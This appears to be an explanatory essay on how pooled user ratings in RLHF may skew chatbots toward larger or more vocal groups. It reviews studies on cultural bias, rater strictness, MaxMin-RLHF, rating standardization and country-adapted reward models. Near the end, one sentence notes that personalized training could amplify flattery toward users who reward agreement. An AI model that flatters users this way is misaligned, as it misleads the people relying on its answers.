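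The size of the overall gap is also hard to interpret, because a 4 for marriage advice may not mean the same as a 4 for attitudes to divorce. Zhang and colleagues, who created the Community Alignment dataset, point out that almost all earlier audits used general surveys in place of preferences about AI answers. Survey answers may not reveal those preferences, since a Nigerian who respects parental authority might still want a chatbot to explain the case for leaving home.

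### Other possible causes

Even if chatbots do lean toward individualism, user feedback is only one possible cause. The table lists evidence that would support each explanation.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training text | The base model already has the same leaning |
| Written guidelines | The leaning changes when the developer changes the rules but keeps the same raters |
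| Paid annotators | The leaning matches the annotators' views better than the users' |
| AI judges | The leaning changes when the developer switches to a different judge |
| Pooled user feedback | The leaning changes with each group's share of the ratings |

A model can answer differently in different languages, apparently because of its training text. Notes from Poland (2025) describes a study in which Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda had older GPT models complete sentences such as "A woman who has an abortion is". GPT-3.5 was 23% more likely to give a liberal answer in Swedish than in Polish, and its Polish answers more often used words such as "murderer". English answers fell in between. Walker and Timoneda attribute the difference to the views of the people who wrote the training text in each language.

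These models' answers didn't reflect one group's views in every language. This pattern more plausibly comes from training text than from user feedback, because raters are unlikely to have rewarded a chatbot for calling women murderers. Feedback could in principle produce the same pattern, since Polish speakers supply nearly all the ratings of Polish answers.

Prompt language still matters in newer models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared answers from several models, including GPT-5, with survey results. Asking in a country's own language brought the answers closer to opinion there in more than 82% of 240 comparisons.

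Written guidelines could push a model's advice in one direction no matter who gives the ratings. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's individualism comes partly from written principles that stress personal autonomy. But GPT-5.4, which has different guidelines, differed from the surveys by almost the same amount (0.92 points, compared with 0.89 for Claude), so Claude's principles are unlikely to be the main cause.

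Paid annotators may favor the values of their own countries. Ryan and colleagues note that the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that most later datasets of human preferences don't describe who made them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Either way, the developer chooses the annotators, so the annotators' influence doesn't depend on how many users a country has or how vocal those users are.

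AI judges can replace human raters altogether, as GPT-4 did for Starling, Tülu and Zephyr. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked five people in each of 12 countries whether AI answers showed faults such as stereotyping or encouraging delusions. The majority view was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 questions. The AI judge they selected matched the majority view in each country about 68% of the time. Five people can't represent a country, but a developer who relies on one AI judge could miss real differences between countries, no matter how much feedback their users send.

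### The largest group may not be American

Americans and English speakers are a minority of ChatGPT's users, so favoring the largest group would not necessarily favor them. If larger groups had more influence, ChatGPT would shift toward Indian preferences as its use in India grew. Pooled feedback could move away from American preferences even if English remained the most common language, because many people who write in English live outside the United States.

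A chatbot can lean toward American opinion even when its developer isn't American. Liu and colleagues compared the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with public opinion in 66 countries on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When they asked in English, the model scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.82 for China. Asking in Chinese raised the score for China to 0.85, still below the American score. They suggest the cause is the large amount of English and Spanish text online, although this doesn't explain why the model also matched opinion in Slovakia and Mongolia surprisingly well. The study doesn't establish whether DeepSeek trained on user ratings, so it is evidence for another cause of American leanings but not evidence against an effect of feedback.

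### The case for serving the majority

Some people may see nothing wrong with a chatbot that follows the majority. A chatbot needs a default length and tone, and if 80% of users prefer short answers, short ones will disappoint the fewest people. Liu and colleagues make a related argument about opinions. Since no model can match every country, they treat the average of human opinion as an ideal goal. By this standard, DeepSeek-R1's opinions are too close to those of a few developed countries and too far from those of most others, including Egypt and Myanmar.

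If some users give feedback more often than others, a minority of users may supply most of the ratings, so someone who believes in majority rule should want to correct the pool. The result also depends on whether an average of human opinion gives equal weight to every person or to every country, because India would count for far more if every person had equal weight.

Another objection is that a mild majority preference can override a strong minority one, as in the Pell Grant example. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose a method that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. They tested it with simulated users from two groups and compared the trained chatbot's answers with the starting model's. In one test, the chatbot won 57.8% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 55.6% by the second's. A chatbot trained on a single reward model, with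 ten times as many users from the first group, won 56.0% and 45.0%.

The minority gained a lot in this test and the majority lost nothing, but the test used only 50 prompts, so the small difference for the majority could be due to chance. When two groups want opposite things, such as a chatty or a formal answer to the same question, improving the results for one group must make them worse for the other.

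### Changing only who gives the feedback

The most direct test of the claim is to train copies of one model on the same feedback, changing only each group's share. Chakraborty and colleagues did this using GPT-4 to simulate users with different preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
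|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the majority was only twice the size of the minority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. In tests of the trained chatbots with three pairs of groups, the minority's win rate also fell, from 52–54% when the groups were equal in size to 45–46% at a ratio of 10:1.

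The researchers also prove a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of a model that represents only one group:

$$\text{distance} \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features the reward model uses. If a group's share falls from a half to a tenth, the minimum distance rises by 80%. For a group with ordinary preferences, $\epsilon$ is small and the group's share matters much less.

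Simulations that give groups sharply different instructions probably exaggerate the effect of pooling ratings from real countries. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and found that models trained on different social groups' preferences behaved differently. But some of the differences in the ratings could come from response style. For example, Black participants rated the answers' emotional awareness 44% higher than White participants did.

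In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the closest test with real preferences, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained copies of a Llama model on comparisons from the PRISM dataset. One copy used the comparisons of all 1,394 raters without reweighting. A second used the same comparisons but weighted the raters to match the US population in characteristics such as age, religion and education. A third used only comparisons from a panel of 145 raters chosen to match that population.

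GPT-5.2 then judged how well the models' answers followed 75 principles written and voted on by about 1,000 Americans. The reweighted model beat the unweighted one 52% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The panel's model beat it 62% of the time.

The 52% result shows the effect of group shares more clearly, because both models learned from the same comparisons. But the reweighting also removed the extra influence of people who had supplied many comparisons. The panel had only a tenth of the data, so its model was trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. Sana and colleagues shortened its training to check whether this repetition explained the result, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

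Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so the experiment didn't test national influence. It also started from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. If supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's values, as Bhatia and colleagues found, feedback could have changed this model's values more than it could change a commercial chatbot's.

To test how a country's share of the ratings affects a chatbot, researchers would need raters from two countries to judge the same pairs of answers. They could then train several chatbots, changing one country's share from 10% to 90% while keeping the prompts, answers and number of comparisons fixed. Every training run should start from the same fine-tuned model, and some should mix the raters at random to show how much results vary by chance. New raters from both countries would compare the chatbots without knowing which was which.

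If the claim is correct, people in each country should increasingly prefer the chatbot as their country's share of the pooled feedback grows. The effect should be strongest for prompts that could come from either country and weakest for prompts in a language that only one country uses. If the effect is as small as the 52% that Sana and colleagues found, researchers would need about 2,400 independent comparisons just to reduce the margin of error to two percentage points. A company could run the same experiment with its own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it would first have to separate strict raters from dissatisfied ones.

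## Separating rating style from preference

A developer can deal with differences in rating style by collecting feedback in another form or by correcting the ratings afterwards. Neither approach stops a large or vocal group from outweighing a small one. Preventing that requires a change to the training.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

The smallest change to a rating form is a longer scale. Harzing and colleagues compared students' 5-point ratings of what they wanted in a job with 7-point ratings from a later survey in the same 16 countries. Midpoint answers fell from 21.2% to 13.2% and end-point answers from 28.2% to 23.2%, partly because there were more options. Differences between countries also shrank, with the F-value falling by 69% for midpoint responding and 43% for extreme responding, but only 28% for acquiescence, the style that usually shifts averages most.

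Ranking removes the rating scale. Students in the later survey also read four workplace problems, such as a superior who misdescribes a product in front of clients, and ranked the best three of seven solutions. To test whether ranking gave a truer picture, the researchers grouped 20 countries by how similar their answers were. In the rankings, the United States was closest to Ireland and Canada. In the 7-point ratings, it was closest to Malaysia, followed by Greece and Thailand. The researchers attribute the ratings result to response style. But the rankings and ratings covered different subjects, so the difference could be real, since Americans may want the same things from a job as Malaysians do and still handle superiors as the Irish do.

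Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared ratings with pairwise choices as feedback for training language models. People scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better answer in a pair or called it a tie. The researchers converted the scores for 500 pairs into preferences, which matched the direct comparisons in 41% of pairs. In 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in the other 14% the two formats gave opposite winners.

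This inconsistency is about as large as the disagreement between people. If a tie against a winner counts as half a match, the two formats agreed 63% of the time. By the same measure, one person's comparisons agreed with the joint verdict of three others 62.7% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot. When people compared the results with an older OpenAI model's answers, the chatbot won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on scores and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored the answers instead, the two reward models raised the win rate by similar amounts, 5 and 4.3 points. The advantage of comparisons thus depended on how people judged the answers. Because all the training feedback came from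 GPT-3.5, the experiment also didn't test the main reason to prefer comparisons, which is that some raters are stricter than others.

Comparisons cost more to collect than scores. Rating five answers takes five scores, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons. The researchers requested each comparison in both orders and paid $600 for the comparisons, against $150 for the scores. To collect a comparison in a chat window, the developer has to generate a second answer and the user has to read it. Comparisons also don't correct for differences in how much data each country supplies, so a country that supplies 90% of the comparisons still makes up 90% of the pool.

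### Standardizing each person's ratings

If a developer already has scores, the usual correction is to standardize them. This means subtracting a person's average from each of that person's ratings and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i}{\mathrm{sd}_i}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of answer $j$. The table applies the formula to three invented people who each rated four answers from 1 to 5.

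| Person | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Standardized ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.71 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 |
| Ben | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 1.41 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 |
| Chen | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.71 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 |

If Ana and Ben saw the same answers and liked them equally, the formula has correctly removed Ben's habit of choosing the end points. Chen's ratings are harder to interpret, because Chen could be a strict rater who got the same answers as Ana, or someone exactly like Ana who got worse ones. Standardizing produces the same result either way, because it sets everyone's average to zero. It therefore treats all users as equally satisfied overall and erases any real difference between them in overall satisfaction.

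The formula also requires several ratings from each person. If someone's only rating is a thumbs-down, their average equals that rating and their standard deviation is zero, so the standardized rating is zero divided by zero. Subtracting the average without dividing gives a rating of zero, so the complaint is lost. This is typical for a chatbot, since most users leave few ratings or none.

With a few more ratings, the formula works but can give odd results. If a user has clicked thumbs-up nine times and thumbs-down once, the thumbs-down becomes −3 and each thumbs-up becomes +0.33, so a single misclick would count as much as the nine thumbs-up combined.

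Survey researchers disagree about standardization even for long questionnaires. Harzing and colleagues cite advice to use it only when a questionnaire covers many different subjects, because a high average across a few related questions may reflect a real opinion rather than a rating style. This concern may also apply to a chatbot's feedback buttons, which cover only whether the user liked the answer.

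### Blending a person's ratings with everyone else's

A gentler correction uses a person's own ratings only as far as there are enough of them. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences, then estimates an offset and a slope that convert its predictions into each person's scores. Each estimate is a blend:

$$\hat\theta_i = \omega_i\,\hat\theta_i^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_i)\,\hat\theta^{\text{pool}}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}$$

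Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of people's true usual ratings, and $V_i$ is the error variance of the estimate for person $i$, which falls as that person leaves more ratings. Suppose people's usual ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, and one person's ratings vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 20. A single rating gets a weight of 20%, four ratings 50% and 16 ratings 80%. If the overall average is 70 and a new user gives a 20, the estimate of that user's usual level drops only to 60, so the rating of 20 still counts as a complaint.

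Raj tested the method on 1,394 participants in PRISM. Using one offset and slope for everyone gave predicted scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Estimating both separately for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and blending the individual and common estimates reduced it to 23.3. Almost all of the improvement came from the offset. Blending predicted scores better than the common estimate once a person had five ratings, but worse at around three. It made predictions worse for 28% of people.

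The method can't change which of two answers the reward model predicts a person will prefer, because a positive slope never reverses the answers' order. In PRISM, the model predicted 68% of these choices correctly before and after the correction. The slopes are also hard to interpret. Raj finds that they differ mainly because people have different values. Someone who dislikes the answers most people like will have a flat slope, as a restrained rater does, so a developer could mistake that person for a restrained rater.

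### Estimating each rater's thresholds

Rasch models, which psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires, treat a rating as a series of thresholds. To give a 5 instead of a 4, a rater must think the answer good enough to cross the threshold between them. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply such a model to ratings of hate speech. With only one question per answer, it becomes

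$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

where $\theta_n$ is the quality of answer $n$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$ and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for rating $k$. For a thumbs-up, set the only threshold to zero. An answer with a quality of 1 then gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time from raters with a severity of 0 and 50% of the time from raters with a severity of 1. Once the model has estimated the severities, both percentages point to the same quality.

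In this model, all raters share the same thresholds, and a rater's severity moves them up or down together. The model therefore corrects for strictness but not for a tendency to favor the end points or the midpoint. Correcting for those tendencies would require separate thresholds for each rater, four per person on a 5-point scale, and many more ratings to estimate them.

A rater's severity may not be constant either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI models that grade essays, found that the models' severity varied with essay quality. If a chatbot user is stricter than others about mediocre answers but equally generous about excellent ones, correcting with a single severity estimate will raise that user's ratings of excellent answers too far.

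The model also needs different people to rate the same things. When each user rates only answers from their own conversations, no answer has two raters, and the model can't distinguish a severe rater from someone who got bad answers. A reference set solves this problem in the hate-speech dataset, which contains 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 people. Of those comments, 70 have more than 200 sets of ratings each.

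### Rating a shared set of answers

Having all raters score a shared set of responses applies the idea of anchoring vignettes to chatbots. In the simplest design, every rater scores every item. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative teams, four raters scored all 148 submissions. The strictest rater averaged 3.05 and the most generous 5.36, but this gap did not affect comparisons between teams because the same four raters scored every team.

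Chatbot users rate different conversations, so to compare how they use the scale, a developer can occasionally show them answers from a fixed set. Suppose a bad answer and a good one from this set average 2 and 5 in country A, and 2 and 3.5 in country B. One point in B then equals two points in A, so a 3 that a user in B gives in their own conversation corresponds to a 4 in A. Unlike standardization, this conversion preserves real differences in satisfaction, as long as people in both countries understand the fixed answers in the same way and rate them as they would rate answers in their own conversations.

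The number of shared answers matters. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested a similar correction on AI judges and found no reliable improvement with fewer than about 40 human-rated examples. Few users would rate 40 test answers. Even the six annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), who compared pairs of answers to coding prompts, shared only two of their 12 items.

A developer could spread the work by asking each of 1,000 users per country to rate two of the 40 answers. Every answer would then get 50 ratings per country, enough to estimate how the country as a whole uses the scale but not how any one person does. The studies of shared items described here used annotators and AI judges, so they don't show whether ordinary users would take the task seriously.

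### A separate baseline for each language

A language baseline needs no extra ratings. The developer subtracts each language's average rating from every rating in that language, so that every language averages zero. With a thumbs-up scored as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, if 60% of Croatian ratings and 80% of English ones are thumbs-up, a thumbs-up becomes +0.4 in Croatian and +0.2 in English, and a thumbs-down becomes −0.6 in Croatian and −0.8 in English.

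This would remove the incentive in the Croatian case, because the reward model could no longer learn that Croatian text gets low ratings. But the developer has to subtract the baseline before training the reward model. Subtracting it later, from the predicted rewards for all answers to a Croatian prompt, would lower every reward by the same amount, so an English answer would keep its unfair advantage.

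Using a baseline, like standardizing, relies on the assumption that people are equally satisfied in every language. The harm from a wrong assumption depends on how the developer uses the adjusted ratings. In training, a better Croatian answer still gets a higher reward than a worse one, even if Croatian answers are generally bad. But the adjusted ratings can't show which language needs improvement, because every language has the same average. A developer should keep the original ratings for that purpose.

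A baseline also does little to correct differences between countries that share a language, and separate baselines by region might not help much. Raj tested whether region, age, gender, education, politics or English fluency explained people's offsets in PRISM. Only gender had a statistically significant effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. But everyone in PRISM wrote in English, so the result doesn't show how much offsets differ between languages.

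### Giving smaller groups more influence

After any of these corrections, a group that supplies more ratings still has more influence. The direct remedy is to weight ratings so that each group has the same total influence. If one group supplies 900 ratings and another 100, each rating from the smaller group counts nine times as much as one from the larger.

Equal weights make the result noisier. In this example, the developer has 1,000 ratings, but the pooled average is only as precise as an average of 360 equally weighted ratings. A few unusual people in the small group can also have a large effect. And someone has to decide what counts as a group, since splitting a country into two groups would double its influence.

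MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues designed to help the worst-off group, doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, retrains the models on their assigned users, and repeats. In tests with simulated users, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The chatbot's training then maximizes the lowest of the groups' average rewards:

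$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the chatbot to raise that group's reward. The table shows, for three pairs of simulated groups, how often the smaller group preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the starting model's.

| Pair of groups | One reward model, 10:1 ratio | One reward model, equal numbers | MaxMin |
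|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Equal numbers of users in each group account for roughly half to four-fifths of the improvement, so a developer could get much of the benefit from a simpler method. But the groups in the middle column actually had equal numbers of users, and giving more weight to a few ratings wouldn't add the information that the extra users supplied.

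MaxMin brings back the problem of rating style because it compares rewards between groups. If two groups are equally satisfied but one rates a point lower, the algorithm will treat the stricter group as worse off and keep prioritizing it in training. Training reward models on comparisons doesn't solve this, because each model's zero point is arbitrary. The groups would need a common scale, perhaps based on a shared set of answers.

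Very small groups are also a problem, because each reward model learns only from its own group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin served a minority poorly when that minority supplied less than about 20% of the data. They propose a reward model with one part that learns from everyone and a small separate part for each group. In a test on film reviews with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69. Perfect knowledge of the minority's preferences would have given 0.81. On mathematics problems, the method helped minorities of 1% to 10% but did worse than MaxMin at 15% and 20%. These groups were simulated too, and were designed to share some preferences.

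### Adapting a reward model to a country

Instead of looking for one compromise, a developer can train a reward model for each country. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, propose a method, SCPO, that concentrates on what is distinctive about a country's preferences:

1. An existing global reward model scores both answers in each comparison made by people in the country.
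2. A filter keeps mainly the comparisons in which the global model disagrees with the person's choice.
3. Each remaining comparison gets a weight, which is smaller when the disagreement is larger.
4. A copy of the global model trains on the weighted comparisons.

The weight is

$$W = \min\!\left(e^{(r_+ - r_-)/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the global model's scores for the answer the person chose and the one they rejected, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta$ at 1, a comparison counts 37% if the global model prefers the rejected answer by one point and 5% if it does so by three. The researchers reason that mild disagreements reflect subtle cultural differences, while strong ones are more likely to be errors or extreme views.

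That reasoning is open to doubt, because a country might differ most from the rest of the world on the subjects its people care about, such as religion. Disagreement with the global model isn't always cultural, either. In one of the paper's examples, a Canadian asked about learning Japanese and preferred a normal answer to one written as if the chatbot were a 58-year-old learner. The global model strongly favored the second answer, which looks like a simple mistake by the model.

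Oh and colleagues tested SCPO on PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They trained the reward model on data from most participants in each country and measured how often it predicted the choices of the rest.

| Reward model | Average of seven countries | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6% | 51.6% |
| Ordinary training on the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 60.9% |
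| Filter only | 46.9% | 52.9% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 56.8% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 63.4% |

The paper reports gains of up to 7 points over ordinary training, but only Mexico's gain came close to that. The average gain was 0.6 points, and accuracy fell in four of the seven countries. Tuning raised the average gain to 1.3 points, but this figure is probably somewhat too high because the tuned settings match the ones that scored best on the test comparisons. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, the full method did worse than ordinary training (61.4% against 62.9%).

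The filter has a practical advantage in that it reduces the training data by between half and two-thirds. In one test, the comparisons it selected gave an accuracy of 63.7%, against 60.3% for the same number picked at random. But using the filter without the weights is risky, because a model trained only on disagreements learns to contradict the global model even when most people in the country agree with it. This explains why the filter-only model's average accuracy fell below 50%.

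The researchers also used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. They measured how closely a reward model's scores for the answer options matched the share of people who chose each one. SCPO raised the average match across Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, although the match fell slightly in Australia. The researchers left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there on PRISM. They also compared SCPO with the unadapted global model, so ordinary training on each country's data might have produced some of the same gain.

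### One compromise, or a model for each country or person

The benefit of a separate model for each country depends on how much people within a country agree. Suppose 60% of users in one country prefer formal answers and 40% prefer chatty ones, while the shares are reversed in another country of the same size. Using one style for both countries suits 50% of users. Using each country's majority style suits 60%, and using each person's preferred style would suit everyone. Adapting to the country therefore achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement.

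The other 40% may be worse off than the numbers indicate, because a Mexican user who gets "Mexican" answers they don't want has to deal with a stereotype as well as the wrong tone. Oh and colleagues warn that treating a country as one culture can hide its minorities, and that the same technique could produce propaganda tailored to a region. Such a model could also easily misrepresent a country. All the conversations in their data were in English, so the models for Chile and Mexico learned nothing from people who write to chatbots only in Spanish.

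Adapting to individuals avoids national stereotypes but requires feedback from each person. It could also make flattery worse, because a user who rewards agreement would get more of it, with no other raters to balance the effect. A developer could start from a country's average and shift toward the person's own preferences as ratings arrive, using the same kind of blend as Raj. But in most products, most users never rate anything, so the model would keep using the country's average for them.

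Developers can add a setting that lets users choose simple matters of style, such as short or long answers or a formal or chatty tone. The setting works from the first conversation, and developers don't have to guess someone's preferences from their country. But it only covers preferences that people can describe in advance, and many users never open the settings, so developers still have to choose a default.
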